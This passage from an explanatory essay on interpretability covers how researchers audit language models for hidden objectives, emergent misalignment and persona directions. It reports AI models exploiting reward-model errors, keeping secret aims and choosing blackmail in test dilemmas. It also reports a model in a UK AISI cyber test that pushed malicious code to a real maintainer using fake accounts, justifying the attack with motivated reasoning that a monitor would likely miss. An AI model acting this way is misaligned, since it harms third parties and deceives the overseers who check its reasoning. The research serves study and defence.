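Many details are nevertheless false. The passages sometimes describe sentences that the model never read, and training did not make such errors less common. When the researchers compared the passages with the text, general themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to check individual claims. All these comparisons concern claims that can be checked against the text, which is not possible for claims about what a model suspects or wants.

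The researchers edited passages to see how the model would respond. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the passage to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

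Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied the natural language autoencoder to the reward-model sycophant. An AI agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd behaviours exploited errors in reward models. Agents with the autoencoder could do this without access to the training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. A typical agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found passages in the autoencoder's output describing this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Both kinds of autoencoder had been trained on text that did not mention the Oxford study.

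The success has limits. The natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the sycophant, so its weights already contained what the sycophant had learned about the study. It worked at a layer just before the middle of the network, but at a later layer its passages mentioned particular biases but never reward models. An auditor who did not know the answer would not know which layer to trust. When an agent could search only the first-stage training data, it often found the invented study almost at once, and the autoencoder did not help.

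### Training models to report on themselves

A more direct approach is to train the model to answer truthfully and then ask it what it is pursuing. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answers a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then says honestly whether its answer was true. They then gave it long tasks with a second aim, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep that aim secret.

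The original model always denied having a hidden aim. After the training, its answers distinguished runs with a hidden aim from runs without one with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. (F1 combines the share of hidden aims detected with the share of detections that are correct.) Follow-up questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task.

But the model could read the secret aim in its instructions, and the training made it more likely to repeat what it had read. This doesn't show that a model can report an aim that training has put into its weights. The model even reported aims that it had failed to carry out, and its greater tendency to report secret aims did not make it any less likely to pursue them.

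Introspection adapters address objectives in the weights. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, started with one model $M$ and fine-tuned it into hundreds of versions, each with a known behaviour. One introduces extra mistakes when asked to correct spelling, for example. They then trained a single small set of additional weights $A$, the adapter, that makes each version describe its own behaviour. If $\Delta_i$ is the change to the weights that produces version $i$, $x$ is a question such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and $y$ is the correct description, training minimises

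$$\mathcal{L}(A)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The same adapter has to work for every version, so it cannot succeed by memorising one answer. It is then tested on new models with behaviours that were not in its training.

On AuditBench, agents with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for the plain-text tool, so the adapter's lead may be very small. Its lead over other white-box methods is clearer, as the best of them scored 44%.

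In a replica of the reward-model sycophant, the model reported 2 of the 52 behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it, including one that nobody had directly trained. Its reports never mentioned trying to get high scores from reward models. The natural language autoencoder, by contrast, helped agents find the link to reward models but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. The two studies used different base models and tests, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, a tool can help reveal many of a model's behaviours without revealing the objective that connects them, or the reverse.

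In another test, Shenoy and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter often made these models report that they would comply with harmful requests, but they never mentioned a cipher. The ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages, and training had never required the models to produce them. So the adapter seems to draw on what training changed in the models' own replies.

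Self-reports were also worse when a behaviour was in the starting model before the researchers trained the adapter. Models described such behaviours in 8–10% of answers, compared with 22–26% when the researchers added the same behaviours later. An objective that developed during ordinary training would be part of the starting model, so the lower range may better indicate how often a model would describe it.

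### Suppressing what the tools find

If a feature is part of the mechanism behind an objective, suppressing it should change the behaviour. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, tested this with a method that looks for whatever is unusual about a model. They trained a shared dictionary of features on four language models, then described a fifth model's activations $h$ as well as they could with the same features. If $z$ is the list of shared features active on a text, and $D$ converts them into the fifth model's activations, what remains is

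$$r=h-Dz$$

A second sparse autoencoder, trained on $r$ alone, then finds features that the four reference models cannot account for.

Wu and Che planted three objectives in each of two models: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for ancient astronomy, and arguing for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, the planted objective was the highest-ranked feature in $r$. They also tried two standard methods on one of the models, and the best matching features ranked ninth and twelfth. Suppressing the top six directions while the model wrote eliminated the planted behaviour, which had appeared in every answer.

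This is strong evidence that the directions are causally relevant, but it doesn't establish their role. The feature for the dessert was most active on phrases like "signature mousse cakes". It might represent the aim of promoting the dessert, or only the topic, and suppressing either would stop the advertisements. The control prompts add little evidence, because the model had not advertised the dessert in response to them even before the intervention. Wu and Che acknowledge that suppression can make answers generic. They ranked the features by comparing texts with and without the planted behaviour, so an auditor who didn't know which behaviour to look for would have a harder task.

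Editing the feature would be more informative than suppressing it. If the edit made the model promote a different dessert just as persistently, the activations would more plausibly represent the target of an objective.

### Whether planted objectives are too easy to find

Many of these successes may depend on how researchers plant objectives. They usually take a finished model and train it briefly on one thing. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this leaves an obvious mark. One can run the original model and the altered one on $n$ unrelated texts $x_i$ and average the difference in their activations:

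$$\delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_{\text{altered}}(x_i)-h_{\text{original}}(x_i)\big)$$

Adding a multiple of $\delta$ to the activations often makes the model write about what it was trained on, even when the prompt is unrelated. Mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning weakened this effect. An objective that emerged gradually from months of varied training might not produce it at all.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method affects what interpretability tools find. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk they used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. Four interpretability tools gave very different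 results on models that behaved alike. No training method consistently produced the most readable models across quirks, tools and base models.

Two findings support the worry about realism. Models were often harder to read when the researchers introduced the quirk during a stage of original training instead of adding it afterwards. They were harder still to read when the researchers trained a clean model of a different design on the answers of a model that had the quirk. These models had only about a billion weights each, and the quirks were not objectives in any strong sense. But a tool's good score on one kind of planted model is a poor guide to its performance on another.

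But realism doesn't always make a planted behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, point out that planting a behaviour can damage a model. They re-examined 80 models from *Pando* and found that the models' written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original model's. When they planted the same rules by a gentler method, the models recovered much of their general ability, and the logit lens improved most on those that recovered most. Across 19 models from the lottery study, the logit lens also worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Some tools may therefore have failed because planting the behaviour had damaged the model.

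Wang and colleagues built their own set of 163 models with biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients. To limit the damage, they suggest moving the altered weights part of the way back to the original ones:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{altered}}$$

In one model with a bias about age, the bias was as strong at $q=0.8$ as at $q=1$, while the model's other abilities moved back towards normal. Mixing in ordinary conversations, the remedy that Minder and colleagues had recommended, made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. The models' activations had shown almost no obvious traces even without this remedy.

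The relation between realism and detection varied even within this set. Racial biases were easier to see in the activations of models that had kept more medical knowledge, but gender biases were harder to see in models that had kept more conversational ability. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that realism causes the difference.

Testing tools on behaviour that nobody planted answers the objection better. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a message written entirely in English. The natural language autoencoder's passages repeatedly described the user as a Russian speaker, well before the message contained any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. This was a training error rather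 than an objective, but it shows that the tool can be useful on an accidental quirk.

### What a correct guess establishes

Recovering a correct description of a planted objective does not show that the network contains a matching structure. The auditor may have inferred the description from behaviour, as the AuditBench agent did when it noticed that a model flattered everyone. A model can also produce a correct description by continuing a document that describes it or by repeating an instruction from its prompt.

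In the one benchmark with an exact answer, Zhong and colleagues wrote the planted rule as a decision tree and kept only models that followed it more than 95 per cent of the time on test cases. They explicitly avoid claiming that a model encodes the rule as that tree. The network might instead approximate the tree with many overlapping associations. An auditor who recovered every branch would have the right rule but could still be wrong about the mechanism.

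The audits of the reward-model sycophant come closer to the mechanism, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted an audit as successful if it established that the model contained knowledge of its biases as a documented phenomenon. A model could contain that knowledge without having an objective based on it. Lindsey and colleagues added evidence suggesting that the knowledge is part of an objective. They found that the relevant features are active throughout the Assistant's conversations and promote behaviours that nobody rewarded, and that suppressing the features mostly removes those behaviours. These findings support a causal match for the general strategy, though not for the chocolate habit.

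None of this isolates a preference that researchers could change while leaving the rest of the model intact. The closest attempt tested a simpler case, in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the autoencoder's passages about the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty" and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change.

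The edit changed the model's representation of what the formula rewarded, just as editing the cheese channels changed the maze agent's representation of where the cheese was. It did not locate what made the model respond to the reward.

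## Whether descriptions of a model's character pick out what drives it

Most people describe chat assistants in terms of character. Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful and honest, and a user who receives cruel advice may call a model malicious. These words imply that a single trait lies behind different behaviors. Someone who calls a colleague honest, for example, expects her to admit her mistakes as well as report her expenses correctly. If "honest" or "malicious" names a cause inside a language model, training that changes the trait in one setting should change it in others too, and researchers should be able to find the cause and alter it directly.

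### A narrow lesson that spreads

Some training on a narrow task also changes how a model responds to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short exchanges, all of them coding tasks, in which the assistant gives the user code with a security hole and doesn't mention the hole. They then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On the eight questions they chose for their main test, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, including recommendations that AIs enslave people and dangerous advice to users. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

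"Malicious" fits the model trained on insecure code better than "willing to do anything". Betley and colleagues compared it with a version of GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests far more often, but it was more hostile when nobody had asked for hostility.

The effect depends on what the code implies about its author. In a control experiment, the replies contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and explained that they needed it for a computer security class. Models trained on this version showed almost no misalignment elsewhere. This fits the persona selection model, because a security hole is evidence of a bad character only if nobody requested it. If the user asks for the hole, every character might supply it equally often, say 80% of the time, so the careful Assistant stays as probable as before.

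Developers can use the same effect on purpose. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to show the unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards. In one demonstration, every reply in the training data was in Spanish and in capital letters. When they told the model in the training prompts that it always speaks Spanish, it later answered in English but still in capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put little pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general. Similarly, an instruction to be malicious reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

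Even without inoculation, misalignment spreads unevenly, and most of GPT-4o's answers stayed ordinary. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on a test question before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Some of the unevenness therefore comes from the original model, and "it has become malicious" is too simple a description even of a model that plainly changed for the worse.

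### Looking for the trait in the activations

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI led by Miles Wang trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and listed the features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. They then steered the model with each of the top candidates separately. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made such answers less common.

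Several other features that could produce misaligned answers seemed to track sarcasm or satire rather than malice, so some of what looks like ill will may be closer to a parody of advice. The change was also shallow, since further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's normal behavior.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, started from the name of a trait instead of from a model that had gone wrong. A language model turned the name and a short description into pairs of opposite instructions, such as to be evil or to be kind, and into questions that would bring out the difference. The researchers collected replies under both instructions and averaged the activations $h$ over each reply. The vector for the trait is

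$$v=\mathbb{E}[h\mid\text{the reply shows the trait}]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid\text{it does not}]$$

They did this mainly for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts, in two open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Adding a vector brought out its trait. Subtracting it from a model that had acquired the trait reduced the trait, but could also damage the model's general ability. Adding the vector during the training that would otherwise cause the trait often worked better. This works for much the same reason as inoculation. The vector already pushes the model toward the trait, so training doesn't have to change the weights as much to produce it.

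To measure how specific the vectors were, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on many flawed datasets and recorded how far each dataset moved the activations along each vector. Movement along a trait's own vector correlated with the strength of that trait, with coefficients from 0.76 to 0.97. For mismatched pairs, such as the vector for evil and the amount of sycophancy, the coefficients were 0.34 to 0.86. The vectors carry information about their own traits, but the ranges overlap, so different bad traits often rise together.

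Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant character in the activations of three open-weight models. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost. Another model checked whether the replies expressed the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those that did. The roles differed most along a direction with bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The order of the roles along this direction was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

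Lu and colleagues then located the models' default character among the roles. On this first direction, it was 3% of the way in from the end of the range, while on each of the next nine it was at least 27% of the way in. They defined the Assistant axis as the default Assistant's average activations minus the average over all the fully played roles.

Steering a model slightly away from the Assistant made it more willing to take on another identity completely, instead of describing itself, as it normally would, as a language model that could offer legal advice. Stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Steering the other way reinforced helpful and harmless behaviour. Models also moved along the axis without steering, especially when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress,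 Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

To prevent this drift, Lu and colleagues limit how far the activations can move. If $a$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lower end of its normal range, the correction is

$$h'=h+\max(\tau-h\cdot a,\ 0)\,a$$

The formula moves the activations only when the model is outside its normal range, and it moves them back to the edge of that range. This reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable.

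But the axis covers more than helpfulness or honesty. In Qwen 3 32B, the traits at the Assistant's end include "transparent" and "grounded", while those at the other end include "enigmatic" and "dramatic", so the axis mixes candour with a sober manner. The axis also predates post-training. When the researchers ran the same replies through a version of Gemma 2 27B without post-training, they found nearly identical directions, and in pre-trained models the Assistant's end is associated with human helpers such as consultants and coaches. Post-training seems to have moved the model to one end of a range of characters it had already learned from text. Together, the persona directions explain only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. The rest probably reflects a reply's topic and sentence structure.

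### What steering can show about a cause

A direction that produces a trait when researchers add it may not be what normally produces that trait. Suppose a model does something harmful whenever $p+q>1$, where $p$ measures how much it is playing a villain and $q$ measures the pressure to finish a task. Both are usually near zero. Adding 2 to $p$ makes the model harmful, so $p$ passes the usual steering test. Suppose also that in one difficult task $q$ rises to 1.5 while $p$ stays at zero. The model does harm, and subtracting 1 from $p$ stops it, because the sum falls to 0.5. A researcher could easily conclude that playing a villain caused the harm, when it came entirely from the pressure to finish the task.

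Returning $p$ to its usual value is more informative than pushing it further. In the difficult task, $p$ is already at its usual value, so this would change nothing, and the researcher would know to look for another cause. The correction by Lu and colleagues is close to such a test because it only brings activations back to the edge of their normal range. Its success is good evidence that drift along the axis contributes to the harmful replies in those conversations.

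The evidence on emergent misalignment also goes beyond steering. The toxic persona feature became more active in the models that misbehaved, before anyone steered them, and movement along Chen and colleagues' vectors predicted which traits a dataset would produce. "Malicious" therefore corresponds fairly well to something inside these models. However, a vector computed as the difference between two averages includes everything that differs between the two sets of replies, so part of an evil vector's effect may come from tone or vocabulary. These results also do not show that the same direction is involved whenever a model does harm.

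### Reasons, documents and stories

Developers want good traits to spread as easily as bad ones apparently do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies which kinds of training achieve this. Its main test places a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its assigned goal by unethical means. In one, the model learns from emails that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. In the others, it can sabotage a rival AI's research or frame someone for a crime. The study used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were pre-trained before these scenarios were published.

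Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then treated the prompt as the opening of a drama and fell back on how AIs behave in fiction. Safety training had apparently improved how the model portrays Claude more than how it portrays AIs in general.

The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas closely resembling those in the test and trained only on transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new replies under an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about an AI's role and oppose deception, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still did nothing wrong in these replies, but it now tended to discuss its reasons, and training on them worked far better.

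| What Sonnet 4 was further trained on | Tokens | Misaligned actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 22% |
| Near-copies in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies in which it also reasons about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the conversations in the last row, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the assistant only gives advice. It never uses a tool or has anything of its own at stake. Yet this small dataset did as well as a set of near-copies 28 times its size. The quality of the replies mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten them to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

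Training on near-copies did not reduce misalignment in a broader automated audit, in which the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on near-copies and brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

The persona selection model suggests why. An assistant that ignores an opportunity for blackmail could be principled, or it could be too focused on its task to notice. A reply that explains what would be wrong with blackmail is much more likely to come from a principled character, so training on it should do more to change which character the network portrays. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on well-behaved replies was more effective when an instruction to stop at nothing preceded them, the reverse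 of inoculation. This fits the same account, because a good reply is stronger evidence of good character when the prompt has asked for a bad one.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text with no demonstrations. A mixture of documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of it was aimed at blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories, many about keeping calm or setting boundaries in ordinary conversations, cut misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. In a smaller model, the gains persisted through later reinforcement learning. Models that could recall more of the constitution also blackmailed less, so they had done more than memorise the text.

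These results are what we would expect if traits were real units that training can change, but the evidence is behavioural. Nobody looked inside the trained models to see what had changed, and Kutasov and colleagues say they lack a full explanation of why the methods work. The "why" in their title refers to the explanations that the assistant gives users in the training data, with its private reasoning switched off. A model can learn to explain its good conduct without the explanation causing that conduct.

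They also found that the form of the training matters. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of plain chats, which was enough for models used mainly for chat but not for models that act through software tools. Adding tools to the training conversations improved results on the dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use there.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

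In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

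The news site Semafor contrasted this conduct with the statement in Anthropic's constitution that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. But Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the company still judged the behaviour severe.

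One explanation is that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake, since it had written that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by recreating the situation without internet access. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and works from that. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it about the maintainer.

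With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it continued the task instead, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This intervention changed what the model believed, judging by its answers, but didn't change its behaviour, so the supposed belief in a simulation can't be the main cause of the attacks. The explicit order stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs. In this setting, a rule influenced Mythos 5 much more than the knowledge that somebody would be hurt.

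The model may not have known each time that it was doing harm. It was asked the question in a separate run from the task, and the question may have prompted a judgement that it never made while working. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The gap between what models say and what they do also depends on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would cause harm. When they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models, all from Anthropic.

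AISI attributes the gap to a form of motivated reasoning in Mythos 5. For example, the model concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human programmer who uses AI tools would have the same file, so it isn't evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted them in the models' answers. Mythos 5 used them most, more often than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. All of these arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the model to carry on. The researchers think the motive is probably to complete assigned tasks, but they call their evidence for this indirect because they don't know the details of the model's training.

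Anthropic reached a similar view after investigating four separate incidents in which Claude models were told, in an outside partner's tests, that they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the company found that Mythos 5's reasoning in these incidents was also biased towards the claim that its targets were simulated, and that other Claude models had similar problems. Anthropic also concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged one of the incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. The same problem arises when people infer a model's goals from its written reasoning.

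Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. When a model did not try, they looked in its reasoning for the main reason.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
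| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same perfect record, like two mice that both end up at a cheese in the corner. "It respects the limits of its task" may be true of Opus 5.5, but GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about obstacles, and an easier target might have revealed a difference. (GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret, since in 89% of its runs it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated.)

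The improvement in the newer Claude models is also ambiguous because they considered that they might be in a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. They may have better values or may be better at recognising when their values are being tested. AISI says it can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause.

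### Where words for character stop working

"Malicious" would be a poor description of Mythos 5. A model with the trait Betley and colleagues produced is hostile to people who ask it innocent questions, but Mythos 5 gave sensible answers about harm and did the harm while pursuing a goal it had been given. "It does what it takes to finish the task" predicts both its attacks and the obstacles that stopped it. In the terms of the earlier example, the difference was probably in $q$, not $p$, although nobody has published the measurement of Mythos 5's activations that would settle this.

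Descriptions of a model's character are most accurate as claims about what the network represents. Language models contain internal directions that track villainy and resemblance to the Assistant, and they can usually state what an honest agent should do. These directions also affect behavior, but they combine several traits with a manner of speaking, so words for character match them only roughly. The descriptions predict behavior well in conversation, and training a model on reasons for behavior can extend their accuracy to fictional dilemmas very different from the training data. They are least reliable during long tasks, where pressure to succeed builds up and no one asks the model to evaluate its own plan.

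Descriptions of a model's character also become uncertain when the model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being observed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical reading of the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, focuses on evidence from tools that read the model's activations. In 43% of audit transcripts, these tools linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The figures do not show whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, and cheema complains that Anthropic offers little estimate of the effect. But if a model gives an honest answer partly because it thinks it is being tested, calling it "honest" leaves out part of what caused the answer.

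A description of Claude's character may not fully fit the model itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. Claude Opus 4.5, a released model, showed the same difference, and the researchers take this as a sign that it has not fully adopted the Claude persona. If so, the model could correctly recite an accurate description of Claude even though only part of that description governs what the model does.

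## How detailed a description must be to predict behaviour

Useful descriptions of a model fall between two extremes, and how much detail they need depends on how serious a wrong prediction would be. The single word "honest" covers every conversation a model might have, so it is bound to be wrong about some of them. The 3.5 million weights of the maze network describe the mouse without error, but nobody can tell from them which way the mouse will turn without running the network, and running it makes a description unnecessary.

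### Three descriptions of one maze agent

The shortest description of the agent that Mini and colleagues studied is "it seeks cheese". A more detailed one adds a condition: "it goes to the corner unless the cheese is near". Such conditions improve prediction, as their formula with three distances predicted the agent's choices better than always guessing the cheese. A channel-by-channel description would cover what each of the 128 channels halfway through the network responds to and how later layers turn the channels into moves. Researchers have only part of this description, because the eleven known cheese channels don't explain the pull towards the corner.

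The figures in this table are invented. The last row assumes a finished account that leaves out some small effects.

| Description | Correct forecasts at 100 forks | Hours needed to check it | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It seeks cheese | 70 | 4 | Where does the mouse go if the cheese moves? |
| It goes to the corner unless the cheese is near | 82 | 10 | When does it walk past the cheese? |
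| Channel by channel | 90 | 410 | Where does it go if somebody paints a yellow mark on a wall? |

Suppose a wrong forecast costs $c$ hours of work and people will use the description for $n$ forecasts. Lowering the error rate from $e_1$ to $e_2$ is worth $K$ extra hours of checking if

$$n\,c\,(e_1-e_2)>K$$

If each mistake wastes one hour, it takes 50 forecasts ($6/0.12$) to recover the time spent on the condition about nearness, and another 5,000 ($400/0.08$) to recover the time spent on the channel-by-channel account. If each mistake wastes 100 hours, 50 forecasts are enough to recover the time spent on the channel-by-channel account.

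These error rates hold only for mazes like the ones in the test, and extra detail doesn't always help elsewhere. A record of ten thousand past runs is longer than any of the three descriptions but doesn't predict behaviour in a new maze. Detail about the mechanism is more likely to help. In Sokoban, researchers who knew that the network's planned routes fade with distance could explain why it failed on large boards and how to improve it, which they could not have learned from the description "it puts the boxes on the targets".

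### Different simple models for different inputs

Several short descriptions, each used for the inputs it fits, may work better than one long one. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried this in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without mistakes. The network might add the first two numbers and then the third, begin with a different pair, or add all three at once. They wrote each possibility as a small causal model with one intermediate variable. They tested these models layer by layer using interchange intervention accuracy, the share of activation swaps whose results match the small model's predictions.

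The network held the three numbers separately up to layer 4. By layer 11, the finished sum was the only variable the researchers could locate. Between those layers, every informative model was only partly accurate. Among the models in which two numbers had already been added, the one that added the first two did best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and reaches the second number before the third. The finished sum passed the test perfectly at every layer, but this is trivial because it means only that something in those activations determines the answer.

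Pîslar and colleagues infer that a middle layer represents different quantities for different inputs. Their combined model therefore assigns each input to one of the small models, and it can leave some inputs without an internal account. They score the result on faithfulness, which is the interchange intervention accuracy, and on strength, which is the number of inputs that receive an account with some internal structure. Both scores are necessary because a swap cannot refute an account that explains nothing, so such an account is perfectly faithful.

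To illustrate the trade-off with the mouse, suppose that "it heads for the cheese" gets every swap right in 60 of 100 mazes, "it heads for the corner" does so in 25 others, and both fail in the remaining 15. Applying the cheese description everywhere explains all 100 mazes with 60% faithfulness. Applying it only where it works explains 60 mazes with 100% faithfulness. Using each description where it works explains 85 mazes with 100% faithfulness, and applying the cheese description to the last 15 as well explains all 100 with 85% faithfulness. In the real experiments, on addition and a logic task, combined models also explained more inputs than single models at every level of faithfulness.

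Some of this gain could come from choosing the description after seeing the result. A researcher who sorts mazes into "cheese" and "corner" afterwards will score better than one who must use a single label throughout, even if both labels are poor. To predict behaviour in a new maze, the researcher needs a rule, fixed in advance, for which description applies, such as "unless the cheese is near".

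### Noticing when a familiar mechanism stops working

Researchers could use a mechanism they have found on familiar inputs to predict when a model will fail on unfamiliar ones. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this idea on five tasks. In one, a language model reads a price range and an item's price, then judges whether the price falls within the range. The familiar prompts use dollars. Some unfamiliar ones replace the dollar sign with a lira sign, which should not change the answer. In another task, the researchers changed the language of the names in a sentence. Changes like these lowered the models' accuracy, and the researchers tried to predict which answers would be wrong.

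The stronger of their two methods is counterfactual simulation. Suppose we have already used swaps to find activations $V$ that encode which side the cheese is on, and the mouse now enters a maze with purple walls for the first time.

1. The researchers run the network on the purple maze, note which way the mouse turns and record $V$.
2. They copy $V$ into runs on many familiar mazes that the mouse has solved.
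3. They measure how strongly the mouse now favours the turn it made in the purple maze.

If it favours that turn in almost every familiar maze, the turn in the purple maze probably came from the usual mechanism and is likely to be right. If it doesn't, something else produced the turn. The score is an estimate of

$$P(Y\mid V)=\mathbb{E}_B\big[P(Y\mid V,B)\big]$$

where $Y$ is the turn in the purple maze and $B$ is everything in the familiar mazes' activations apart from $V$.

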